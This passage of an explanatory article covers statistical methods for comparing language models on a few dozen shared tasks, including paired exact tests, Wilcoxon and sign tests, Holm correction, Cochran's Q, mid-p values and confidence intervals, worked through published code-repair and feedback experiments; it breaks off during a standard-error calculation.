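# Comparing AI Models on a Few Dozen Cases: Variance, Paired Tests and Effect Sizes

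## The set-up: several models, the same few dozen cases

Researchers who study language models, the systems that write text and computer code in answer to instructions, commonly compare several models on a small shared set of tasks. They choose a few dozen tasks, have every model try each one under two or more conditions, and report which condition or model did better. A count of, say, 21 successes out of 30 is hard to interpret, because a different 30 tasks, or a second try at the same ones, could have given 18 or 25. Statisticians have had tools for this problem since the 1920s and 1930s, and they still argue about how to use them.

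A *case* is one task on which a model gets a score, also called an item, question or problem. A *condition* is whatever the researchers change on purpose between attempts. In a feedback experiment, it is the kind of message a model gets before it tries again, such as a test report or a bare statement that the code is wrong. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a case. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same case can end differently.

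García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, had seven models write control software for simulated machines, for example a program that turns a tank's pump on when the level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. They set five such tasks under four conditions. With no feedback at all, a model handed in one program without any testing tools. Under "own tests", it could build and test its work before handing it in, but learned nothing from the hidden tests that decided the grade. Under "pass/fail", it could hand in again after hearing only whether the hidden tests had passed, and under "full report" it also got their detailed output. Every model did every task three times under every condition. That makes 420 runs, and 15 for each pairing of a model with a condition. The counts of successful runs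 out of 15 were these:

| Model | No feedback | Own tests | Pass/fail | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing a cell by 15 gives a *success rate*. For example, gpt-5.4-mini with its own tests has 8 successes, or 53%. Those 15 results come from five cases, each run three times, so they aren't equivalent to 15 separate cases. Such tables stay small largely because of cost. One more task in this design would add 84 runs, each with a time limit of an hour.

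Other feedback experiments use more cases and fewer repeats. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) covers four models, two programming languages and 32 hard problems. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models play the same 50 text-adventure games under four kinds of feedback. A study can also count fewer cases than it starts with. *Seq@K* (2026), a benchmark of repeated attempts with feedback, excludes defective cases, which leaves 45 and 40 in two sets of coding tasks. Only these *valid cases* count in the denominator.

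### The noise in a single rate

Take a model that solves 21 of 30 cases, or 70%. If someone drew another 30 cases of the same kind, the rate would almost certainly come out a little different. The usual rough measure of how different is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of cases. The square root gives the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, and multiplying by 1.96 stretches it to a distance that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For p = 0.7 and n = 30 the root is 0.084 and the margin 0.164, or about 16 percentage points. So the 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to about 86%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases: 120 of them for a margin of 8 points.

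The formula is an approximation, and it breaks down near the ends of the scale. For gpt-5.4's 15 out of 15 it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that another run could not fail. It also assumes that the cases were drawn at random from a larger pool, which is often untrue of AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used random sampling of tasks. Only 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

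### Comparing two conditions on the same cases

Suppose a model solves 21 of 30 cases under condition A and 24 under condition B. With a margin of error of around 16 points on each total, the 10-point gap is hard to distinguish from chance using the totals alone. But the model tried the same 30 cases both times, so we can make a *paired comparison*, which uses each case's result under both conditions.

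The totals 21 and 24 can arise in different ways. The model may have solved the same 21 cases under both conditions and three more under B, or it may have solved 17 under both, four only under A and seven only under B. A case that succeeds under one condition and fails under the other is a *discordant case*, so there are three discordant cases in the first scenario and eleven in the second. The remaining cases, solved both times or failed both times, don't show which condition is better, so the number of discordant cases matters more than the size of the test set. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which compares models before and after extra training on sets of 150 to 198 items, makes this point when explaining its choice of a paired test.

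Paired tests are possible only if someone has published the results case by case. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, presents paired tests for such results and uses unpaired tests where only overall accuracy is public.

To judge how surprising a split is, researchers usually start from a *null hypothesis*, which in most studies is the assumption that the conditions do not differ. Suppose only four of the 30 cases are discordant, and all four favour B. If the conditions did not differ, each discordant case would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Four tosses all land on the same side, heads or tails, one time in eight, so the *p-value* is 0.125. The p-value is the probability, if the conditions did not differ, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant"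 when its p-value is below 0.05.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings. The most common is probably that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It can't be, because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues also stress that the calculation depends on every other assumption in the set-up, including that nobody picked the result for publication because its p-value was small. When there are no real differences, about one test in twenty still gives a p-value below 0.05. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* reports 72 tests on individual runs, and five gave p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce three or four.

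Training seems to prevent fewer misreadings than one would hope. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, gathered 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found misreadings in every group. Presenting an estimate with an interval reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high.

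A p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference is. An *effect size* does, and for success rates the simplest one is the difference in percentage points. In Ray and Goyal's experiment, a program checked each plan that a model proposed and rejected plans with invalid moves. When the program returned only a bare error message, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of the 50 games. When the rejection included the location of the error, the offending command and a list of valid commands, the model won 36. The effect is 44 points, and Ray and Goyal give a 95% *confidence interval* of 28 to 60 points.

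If many researchers repeated the study and each computed a 95% confidence interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided that the method's assumptions hold. The share of intervals that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The 95% describes how the method performs over many studies. It is not the chance that the true difference lies between 28 and 60 in this one study, although people often read it that way.

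The same experiment shows why an interval is useful even when a test finds no significant difference. Ray and Goyal also gave the model the same repair information in two formats, ordinary prose and a record with labelled fields. The model won one more game with the labelled record, an effect of 2 points, and the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 1. The interval runs from −8 to +12 points, so the 50 games are compatible with the labelled record being a fair bit worse than prose or noticeably better. The p-value therefore doesn't show that the format makes no difference, and Ray and Goyal conclude only that they found no evidence of an advantage.

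*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often report the *minimum detectable effect* instead, which is the smallest true difference their study would detect with a given power, usually 80%. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, with 15 results per cell in their table, the minimum detectable effect between two cells is about 44 to 49 percentage points, or roughly seven runs out of 15. If the weaker condition already succeeds 70% of the time, even a perfect score in the other cell would not be a large enough difference.

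Their formula treats the two cells as unrelated groups of runs, so a paired analysis might do somewhat better. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with their remark about gpt-5.4-mini. This model did best with the bare pass/fail signal, and they present that as just the sort of behaviour their benchmark should bring out. But it scored 12 out of 15 with that signal and 11 with the full report, a difference of one run.

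Larger sets can reveal smaller differences, but the improvement is slow. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests language models on applying rules, reports that its 25 cases on one legal question cannot reveal differences smaller than about 20 points, and its 47 cases on another cannot reveal differences below 14. Limited power also means that a repeat study may not reproduce a significant result. Greenland and colleagues point out that if a difference is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, both will find it only 64% of the time. In about one pair in three, only one study will report a significant result, and readers will think the two conflict.

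### The running example: fifty Java programs with a logical error

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) provides a real data set small enough to follow case by case. The paper builds on *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models repair faulty code given different kinds of feedback. It repeats part of that work in the original language, Python, and then adds a new set of cases in Java.

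They drew 50 Java tasks at random from CoderEval, a collection based on real software projects, and checked that each reference solution compiled and passed its tests. Then they had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, plant a logical error in each correct program: a wrong condition, say, or a loop that stops one step early. They confirmed that every damaged program failed the tests that the correct one passed. Finally GPT-4o-mini got one attempt at repairing each program, and the attempt counted as a success if the new version compiled and passed all the tests. (A second set of 50 programs, with errors that stop the code from compiling, is a separate experiment.)

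The model made this attempt under three conditions:

- *Simple feedback* was a fixed message: "The code is wrong. Please fix it."
- *Test feedback* was the output of the failing tests.
- *"Human" feedback* was a debugging comment in the style of an expert. No human wrote it; GPT-4o-mini did. The quotation marks are worth keeping, and the current version of FeedbackEval has dropped the label in favour of "LLM-Skilled" and "LLM-Expert".

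The model repaired 43 of the 50 programs (86%) with simple feedback, 41 (82%) with test feedback and 37 (74%) with "human" feedback. Lalonde and colleagues give a 95% interval for each rate, and the intervals overlap heavily, at about 74% to 93% for simple feedback and 60% to 84% for "human" feedback. This overlap does not settle the comparison, because Greenland and colleagues show that two intervals can overlap while a direct test of the difference gives a small p-value. Each interval is also calculated separately, without using the fact that all three rates come from the same 50 programs.

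GPT-4o-mini is an old model. OpenAI's developer documentation, including the *Changelog* for its programming interface, now points newcomers to a guide for GPT-6.2, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the date on which GPT-4o-mini leaves that interface. The 50 cases therefore don't show what current models can do. The same model also planted the errors, converted the tests to their final format, wrote the "human" comments and made the repairs, and Lalonde and colleagues warn that this may have made the errors easier for it to fix. The study serves here as a data set, so the model's age does no harm. A more serious limit is that the study includes only one model, so comparing models requires other data.

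A paired comparison requires knowing which programs the model repaired under each condition. The paper reports only the three totals and the p-values, but just one arrangement of the 50 cases is consistent with all of them. The table below shows that arrangement, reconstructed from the published figures.

| Simple | Test | "Human" | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaired | repaired | repaired | 36 |
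| repaired | repaired | failed | 5 |
| repaired | failed | repaired | 1 |
| repaired | failed | failed | 1 |
| failed | failed | failed | 7 |

In 43 of the 50 cases the kind of feedback made no difference: the model repaired 36 programs whatever message it got and failed on seven. Only the other seven cases provide evidence about which feedback works better. Simple and "human" feedback led to different outcomes in six of them, and all six discordant cases favour simple feedback, a 6–0 split. Those six programs account for the 12-point gap between the best and worst conditions. Test feedback beats "human" feedback 5–1, and simple beats test 2–0.

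Lalonde and colleagues ran each condition once, so we can't tell from their data whether a second run would again produce seven discordant programs, or whether they would be the same seven.

### Four views of the right method

Analysts disagree about what to do next with a table like this one. Some would run an exact paired test for each model, which uses only the discordant cases and computes how often chance would produce a split at least this lopsided. Others would lead with the size of the difference, here 12 points, put an interval around it, and give the p-value a minor place or none. A third group would fit one statistical model to all the results, across every case, condition and AI model, so that the data on each AI model also help to estimate the effect on the others. Some think seven informative cases are too few for any of these methods and would add cases or runs before computing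 a test.

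## The case for an exact paired test on each model

Analysts who favour an exact paired test want to assume as little as possible about the data. The test uses only how one model's discordant cases split between the two conditions, so it doesn't require many cases or cases of equal difficulty. If the conditions work equally well, a test at the 0.05 level will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time, whether there are 10 cases or 10,000.

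Frank Wilcoxon published a paired test for graded scores in 1945, and Quinn McNemar published one for yes/no outcomes in 1947. Thomas Dietterich compared five tests for machine-learning programs in 1998 and found McNemar's a good choice when researchers can't run each program many times, as is often the case with language models. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) argued for using Wilcoxon's test to compare two programs on many data sets. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) wrote a guide to help language-processing researchers choose a significance test.

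### Pass/fail results: counting coin tosses

Suppose a model solves a certain case with probability q under either condition, and its two attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds under condition A and fails under B is q × (1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is the same. A discordant case, one the model solves under only one condition, is therefore equally likely to favor A or B, like a fair coin toss. This is true for an easy case with q = 0.9 and a hard one with q = 0.1, so the cases don't need to be equally difficult.

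The tosses do need to be independent. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that runs software agents three times on each case, therefore includes a version of the test that uses the majority result of the three runs, so that each case counts once.

The p-value is then a matter of counting. If n cases are discordant and the less successful condition wins k of them,

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ,

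where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1. The bottom line counts all the ways that n coins can land. The bracket counts those that favour the winning condition at least as strongly as the real data do, and the 2 is there because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising.

In the 50 Java repairs of Lalonde and colleagues, simple feedback beat "human" feedback 6–0 on the cases where their results differed. If the two were equally good, each of those cases would be like a fair coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and two of them put every toss on the same side, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. "Human" and test feedback split 5–1. Seven outcomes in each direction are at least that uneven, so p = 2 × 7/64 = 0.219. Simple and test feedback split 2–0, and two tosses match half the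 time, so p = 0.5.

The calculation doesn't use the total number of cases, so a 6–0 split gives p = 0.031 whether the model tried 50 cases or 5,000. A larger gap also doesn't always give a smaller p-value. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify the software they run in, reports p = 0.012 for a loss of 6.3 percentage points, which is the p-value a 10–1 split gives. The gap between simple and "human" feedback in the Java repairs is nearly twice as large, at 12 points, but its p-value is higher because fewer cases are discordant.

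The smallest splits that reach p < 0.05 are worth memorizing because they let a reader judge many published tables without a computer.

| Cases won by the weaker condition | Smallest significant split | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8–1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10–2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12–3 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13–4 | 0.049 |

With five discordant cases or fewer, no result can reach p < 0.05, because even 5–0 has a p-value of 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares AI models with human listeners as judges of flawed recordings, with at most eight clips per comparison. Only two of its 48 comparisons reach p < 0.05, and both are 8–0. In some of the others, every discordant clip favoured the same judge, but there were only five such clips. The paper sensibly treats these results as effects the study was too small to confirm, not as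 evidence of no difference.

### Graded scores: ranking the differences

Some benchmarks give partial credit, such as the number of hidden tests that a program passes. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test uses the extra information. Here are invented scores out of 20 for one model on eight cases:

| Case | Condition A | Condition B | B − A | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | +8 | 7 |
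| 2 | 10 | 13 | +3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | +5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | +3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | +7 | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | 13 | +2 | 2 |

The analyst drops case 3, which shows no difference, and ranks the other seven differences from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs. Cases 2 and 6 tie for third and fourth place, so each gets the average rank of 3.5. The ranks in favour of B add up to 27 and those in favour of A to 1.

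If the conditions work equally well, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs are equally likely. Only two patterns give A a rank sum of 1 or less: the one with no negative differences and the one where only the smallest difference is negative. Doubling this to include equally extreme results in the opposite direction gives a two-sided p-value of 4/128 = 0.031. The simpler *sign test* uses only the number of wins, here 6–1, and gives 0.125. Wilcoxon's p-value is lower because B's only loss was the smallest difference.

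Ranking the differences adds the assumption that a gain of eight tests in one case is a bigger improvement than a gain of three in another. Demšar accepts this for scores on the same scale. He prefers ranking to the t-test, a common test on averages, which relies on the exact sizes of the differences and which a few extreme scores can distort.

Demšar handles zeros differently. He reasons that a tie is evidence for the null hypothesis, so he keeps ties in the ranking and splits their ranks evenly between the two sides, dropping one if their number is odd. The choice can matter. In his own example, two versions of a program that learns decision trees compete on 14 data sets, with 10 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties. Dropping the ties leaves a 10–2 split, with an exact sign-test p-value of 0.039. Splitting them gives 11–3 and a p-value of 0.057. (Demšar counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant, because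 the critical values in his table follow a bell-curve approximation. The same table lists five wins out of five as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.0625.)

Splitting the ties would be a mistake with pass/fail results. "Human" and simple feedback led to the same outcome in 44 of the 50 Java cases. Dividing those equally would turn 6–0 into 28–22 and raise the p-value to about 0.48, only because most of the programs were too easy or too hard to show a difference between the two kinds of feedback.

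If the analyst drops the cases with no difference, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test on pass/fail data is equivalent to the sign test and the exact McNemar test. Every remaining difference is one success gained or lost, so all the differences are the same size and share one average rank. Each rank sum is therefore that rank times the number of cases on its side. In the 6–0 comparison, each case has rank 3.5 and the rank sums are 21 and 0. In the 5–1 comparison, they are 17.5 and 3.5.

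In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both Wilcoxon's test and the sign test. They had models translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back, and tested whether showing the model the original question again at the last step helps. On one benchmark with six languages, the extra context helped Llama in all six, and the sign test was significant. It helped Mistral and GPT-4o-mini in five of six, and those results were not significant. The Java repairs had the same 6–0 and 5–1 splits, counted over programs instead of languages.

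### Models as the coins

Testing each model separately can hide a pattern that runs across the models. Demšar imagines two programs compared on a thousand data sets. The first does better every time, but never by a statistically significant margin. Anyone who counts only significant wins would report none, although a thousand wins out of a thousand can hardly be luck. Separate tests could miss a similar pattern if, say, seven models each do a little better with test reports.

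The natural remedy is a sign test across models, which counts only whether each model does better with A or with B. With M models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴹ, reached when every model favours the same condition. That is 0.0625 for five models and 0.031 for six, so a study of five models can never reach 0.05 with this test, however large and consistent the effect is. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test has the same minimum because it also uses the 2ᴹ patterns of signs.

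García-Carrasco and colleagues tested seven models in their study of control software. Six succeeded more often with the full test report than with no feedback. The seventh, qwen3.5-2B, failed every run under every condition, so it counts as a tie and is excluded. The resulting 6–0 split has a p-value of 0.031. The advantage of the full report over a bare pass/fail signal is much less clear. Four models did better with the full report and two did worse, which gives a p-value of 0.69 on the sign test and 0.25 on Wilcoxon's test.

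Even the 0.031 needs some caution. Five of the seven models belong to the same Qwen family, and all seven worked on the same five tasks. If the full report gave away the solution to one task, it would help every model, so the models' results aren't fully independent.

### Several tests at once

Comparing three kinds of feedback takes three tests, and each test is another chance of a false positive. If no real differences exist and each of the tests has a 5% chance of finding one anyway, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% for three independent tests and 54% for fifteen. Analysts deal with this by choosing a *family of tests*, the set of comparisons over which they want to keep the total risk at 5%. The statistician Sture Holm published the usual method in 1979:

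1. Sort the p-values in the family from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on down to 1 for the largest.
3. If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, raise it to match, and reduce anything above 1 to 1.
4. Call a comparison significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Holm's method keeps the risk of any false positive in a family of comparisons at or below 5%. Suppose that t of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the method reaches the first of these, at least t comparisons are still on the list, so that comparison's unadjusted p-value has to be below 0.05/t to count as significant. Each of the t comparisons has at most a 0.05/t chance of a p-value that low, so the chance that any of them has one is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

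Applied to the Java repairs, the method gives the following results:

| Comparison | Split | Exact p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vs "human" | 6–0 | 0.03125 | 3 | 0.094 |
| Test vs "human" | 5–1 | 0.21875 | 2 | 0.4375 |
| Simple vs test | 2–0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

These are exactly the adjusted values that Lalonde and colleagues published, and none of them is below 0.05.

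The number of tests determines how large a one-sided split must be to reach significance. The table below gives the smallest one-sided split that can be significant when it has the lowest p-value in its family.

| Tests in the family | Smallest significant clean sweep |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6–0 |
| 3 | 7–0 |
| 6 | 8–0 |
| 10 | 9–0 |
| 15 | 10–0 |
| 40 | 11–0 |
| 72 | 12–0 |

Families of this size are easy to reach. Five models with three comparisons each make fifteen tests. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) compares every pair of five models, which makes ten tests for each outcome it measures.

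### One test for all the conditions together

Lalonde and colleagues also ran a test that covers all three kinds of feedback at once. It is called Cochran's Q, after the statistician William Cochran, and it extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions. For k conditions,

Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣC² − G²) / (k × G − ΣL²),

where C is the number of successes under one condition, L is the number of successes on one case, and G is the total number of successes. The top line grows as the conditions' totals move apart. A case that the model solved under every condition, or under none, adds nothing to the bottom line, so once again only the informative cases set the scale.

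The Java totals are 43, 41 and 37, so G = 121 and ΣC² = 4,899. The model solved 36 cases three times, six cases twice and one case once, so ΣL² = 324 + 24 + 1 = 349. Then Q = 2 × (14,697 − 14,641) / (363 − 349) = 112/14 = 8.00, as published. For three conditions, the usual approximation to the p-value is e^(−Q/2), here e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Seven informative cases are few for an approximation, but the p-value can also be computed exactly. Shuffling the three outcomes within each of the seven cases gives 2,187 arrangements, and 42 of them are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 42/2,187 = 0.019.

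The overall test finds a difference among the three kinds of feedback, but after Holm's correction no pair differs significantly. Demšar describes the same situation and attributes it to the pairwise tests being weaker. He writes that one can then conclude only that some of the conditions differ. In his example, which compares four versions of the decision-tree program, the overall test was significant, but no pair was significantly different after a correction for all six pairs. When he compared only the three modified versions with the original, Holm's method found two of them significantly better. He concludes that researchers who want to know whether something beats a baseline should test only the comparisons with that baseline.

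Lalonde and colleagues do this in a second experiment, on the wording of the instructions. Seven versions would make 21 pairs, and they planned only the six comparisons with the baseline version. (All six adjusted p-values were 1, so the saving made no difference there.)

### Which tests belong together

Lalonde and colleagues' other set of 50 Java programs, which have compilation errors, shows how much the choice of family matters. Compiler messages led to 47 repairs, simple feedback to 46 and "human" feedback to 39. The published statistics fit splits of 8–0 for compiler messages over "human" feedback, 7–0 for simple over "human", and 2–1 for compiler messages over simple feedback. The adjusted p-values are 0.023, 0.031 and 1, respectively, so "human" feedback is significantly worse than both others.

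Lalonde and colleagues treated the two sets of programs as two families of three tests, which is reasonable because the errors are of different kinds. But if they had put all six tests into one family, the adjusted p-value would be 0.047 for the 8–0 split and 0.078 for the 7–0 split, and only the first of these two results would still be significant.

No formula determines which tests belong to a family. The choice is honest if the researchers make it before they see the results, which is why many papers separate *planned* comparisons from *exploratory* ones. For planned comparisons, researchers can say in advance what they are testing and how many tests they will run. Exploratory comparisons are those they noticed or added along the way, and the p-values are hints about what to test in the next study.

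Recent papers differ in which comparisons they correct together. *DreamBench-SWE* fixes a family of six comparisons in advance, and the extra ones it reports don't alter the adjusted values of those six. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), on the long-term memory of AI agents, applies Holm's method to some planned families and labels uncorrected results elsewhere as nominal. For comparisons across models it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, as Mazumder and colleagues do. That method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, a looser standard than Holm's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats the 27 comparisons for each of two automatic graders as a separate family, so including the second grader changed none of the first one's adjusted values. This is defensible, though a single family of 54 would have doubled the multiplier on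 the smallest p-value.

Two other papers from 2026 report how many comparisons are in each family and show what the correction does to large families. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models towards a "thinking" or a "feeling" personality and tested how they respond to feedback when recommending films and trips. None of the 72 comparisons in this part of the study survives Holm's correction. None could have, because Liu and colleagues wrote only two versions of each scenario and treated each version as one toss, since the answers within a version are related. By the formula above, two tosses can't give a p-value below 0.5. In one comparison the "feeling" model accepted a suitable film 80 percentage points less often than the "thinking" model, and the p-value was still 0.5. They call their whole analysis exploratory and report the feedback results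 as description only, which seems right.

In another experiment in the same paper, the correction worked as its defenders hope, delaying a real finding until there was better evidence for it. Liu and colleagues measured how often models changed their choice between two gambles after being told the expected payoffs. For one model, the "feeling" version switched less often than the untrained one on all six gambles in a small first experiment. The raw p-value was 0.031, which rose to 0.375 after correction for twelve tests. When they repeated the experiment with twenty gambles, the result was the same on all twenty, and the adjusted p-value fell to 0.00002.

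Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave twelve models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. They counted how often each model rejected the impossible ones. Their family of tests contains 40 exact McNemar tests, 28 of which they specified before the main experiment. They classify tests such as those of a Python tool as exploratory.

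One prompt deducted nine points for a wrong answer and none for "cannot solve". It raised the number of impossible disks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 rejected from 5 to 18 out of 18, a 13–0 split with an adjusted p-value of 0.0095. The same prompt took Opus 5 from 9 to 18 out of 18, a 9–0 split with a raw p-value of 0.004 and an adjusted value of 0.14. Counting only the 28 planned tests would still give an adjusted value of around 0.09 or higher, which is not significant.

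Opus 5 went from rejecting half of the impossible disks to rejecting all of them, without rejecting any possible ones, yet the result counts as not significant because Yang and Wang also tested other models and prompts. Many readers will find this frustrating, and the complaint is fair if they care only about Opus 5. The method is defensible because a paper with 40 tests has 40 chances to produce a striking result, and readers usually see the one that came out best.

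### Is the exact test too cautious?

Some statisticians think the exact test is a poor choice even for a single comparison, because so few discordant cases allow only a few p-values. With six discordant cases, the only possible p-values are 0.031, 0.219, 0.688 and 1, so a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 3.1%. With eight, an 8–0 split gives 0.008 and a 7–1 split gives 0.070, so the rate is 0.8%. With five or fewer, the false positive rate is zero.

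Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated actual error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success probabilities, with a nominal rate of 5%. The exact test's rate averaged 0.9% for studies with 10 to 30 cases. For 35 to 60 cases, it averaged 2.1% and never exceeded 3.1%. They advise against ever using the exact test.

One test they do recommend is the *mid-p* version, which counts the observed split at half weight by subtracting its probability from the exact two-sided p-value. In their example, doctors measured a breathing problem in 21 children before and after a transplant, and eight children changed, seven of them for the worse. The exact p-value is 0.070. The probability of exactly one improvement among eight changes is 8/256, or 0.031, so the mid-p value is 0.039. Across all 9,595 combinations, the mid-p test's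 error rate never exceeded 5%.

*Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares programs that label medical papers, follows this advice and uses the mid-p test whenever there are fewer than 20 discordant cases. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for judging medical AI, describes mid-p as often preferred in small and moderate samples.

For the Java repairs, the choice of test determines whether the result is significant. The probability of a 6–0 split in favour of simple feedback is 1/64, so the mid-p value is 2/64 − 1/64 = 0.0156. Multiplied by three, it is 0.047, which is below 0.05, so with the mid-p test Lalonde and colleagues would have reported that simple feedback is significantly better than "human" feedback.

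One argument for the exact test is that the mid-p test can exceed the 5% limit on false positives for some numbers of discordant cases. With five discordant cases, a 5–0 split has a mid-p value of 0.031 and so counts as significant, but if the conditions work equally well, all five cases will favor the same condition 6.25% of the time. The mid-p test stays below 5% on average because other studies end up with four discordant cases, where no split is significant, or with seven, where only 7–0 is, and that happens by chance 1.6% of the time. Whether this matters depends on whether one wants the limit to hold for studies with the same number of discordant cases as one's own, or on average over all the studies one might have run.

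Fagerland and colleagues' calculations are good evidence that the average is enough for most purposes, and the mid-p test is probably the better default for a few dozen cases. But the researchers have to choose it before they see the data, because switching to it after finding an adjusted p-value of 0.094 would be another way of searching for a significant result.

### A verdict that hangs on one case

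Critics also object to dividing results into significant and not significant. In the Java repairs, one more program fixed under simple feedback but not under "human" feedback would have turned 6–0 into 7–0 and lowered the adjusted p-value from 0.094 to 0.047, making the result significant. The result would also have been significant if Lalonde and colleagues had planned only that one comparison, since its p-value of 0.031 would have needed no correction. Neither change should have much effect on what anyone believes about the two kinds of feedback.

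Careful users of exact tests accept part of this. Lalonde and colleagues write that no kind of feedback was statistically superior on the logical errors, and they warn that the lack of significance in their instructions experiment doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) leaves out any comparison with fewer than 20 discordant pairs because the test would have too little power. That rule would have excluded all of the Java comparisons.

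*What to Admit and How to Present* also set a minimum effect size in advance. One of its methods would pass only if it reduced harmful outcomes by at least 10 points with p < 0.05 and lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points. A rule like this stops a tiny but significant difference from counting as a success. It doesn't help when a study has only six or seven informative cases and the difference may well be large. The exact test can then only return a p-value somewhere near 0.05, and a reader who wants to know how large the difference might be needs an interval.

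## The case for reporting the size of the difference with an interval

Lalonde and colleagues compared simple and "human" feedback on two sets of 50 Java programs, one with logical errors and one with compilation errors, and found almost the same difference in both. Simple feedback repaired 12 percentage points more of the logical errors (95% confidence interval about 2 to 21 points) and 14 points more of the compilation errors (about 3 to 23 points). But only the difference for compilation errors was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.031, compared with 0.094 for logical errors), so anyone who reads only the test results will think the kind of feedback matters for one type of error and not for the other.

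Analysts who lead with the interval argue that a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" hides how large the difference may be.

The best-known source for this view is a statement by the American Statistical Association. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces it as the association's first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Two of the statement's six principles apply directly to small studies: scientific conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. The statement lists confidence intervals among the methods that emphasize estimation over testing, but it doesn't tell researchers to switch to them.

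In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane argued in a *Nature* comment, signed by more than 800 scientists, that researchers should keep p-values but stop using them to sort results into significant and non-significant. In a draft, they wrote that the difference between P = 0.03 and P = 0.06 amounts to one toss of a fair coin. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who signed, wrote in his blog post *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019) that he found this line more confusing than helpful. But it is literally true for an exact paired test, because one more discordant program turns a 5–0 split into 6–0 and halves the p-value.

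Much of the case for reporting intervals rests on how often researchers misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. Berner and Amrhein (2022), in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, checked 48 papers from one biology journal. Of the 41 that described a non-significant result in words, 26 wrongly claimed that there was no effect.

### An interval for the twelve points

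The simplest method treats the two success rates as if they came from unrelated sets of programs. Simple feedback repaired 43 of 50 (0.86) and "human" feedback 37 of 50 (0.74). The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one, is

√(0.86 × 0.14/50 + 0.74 × 0.26/50) = √(0.00241 + 0.00385) = 0.079.

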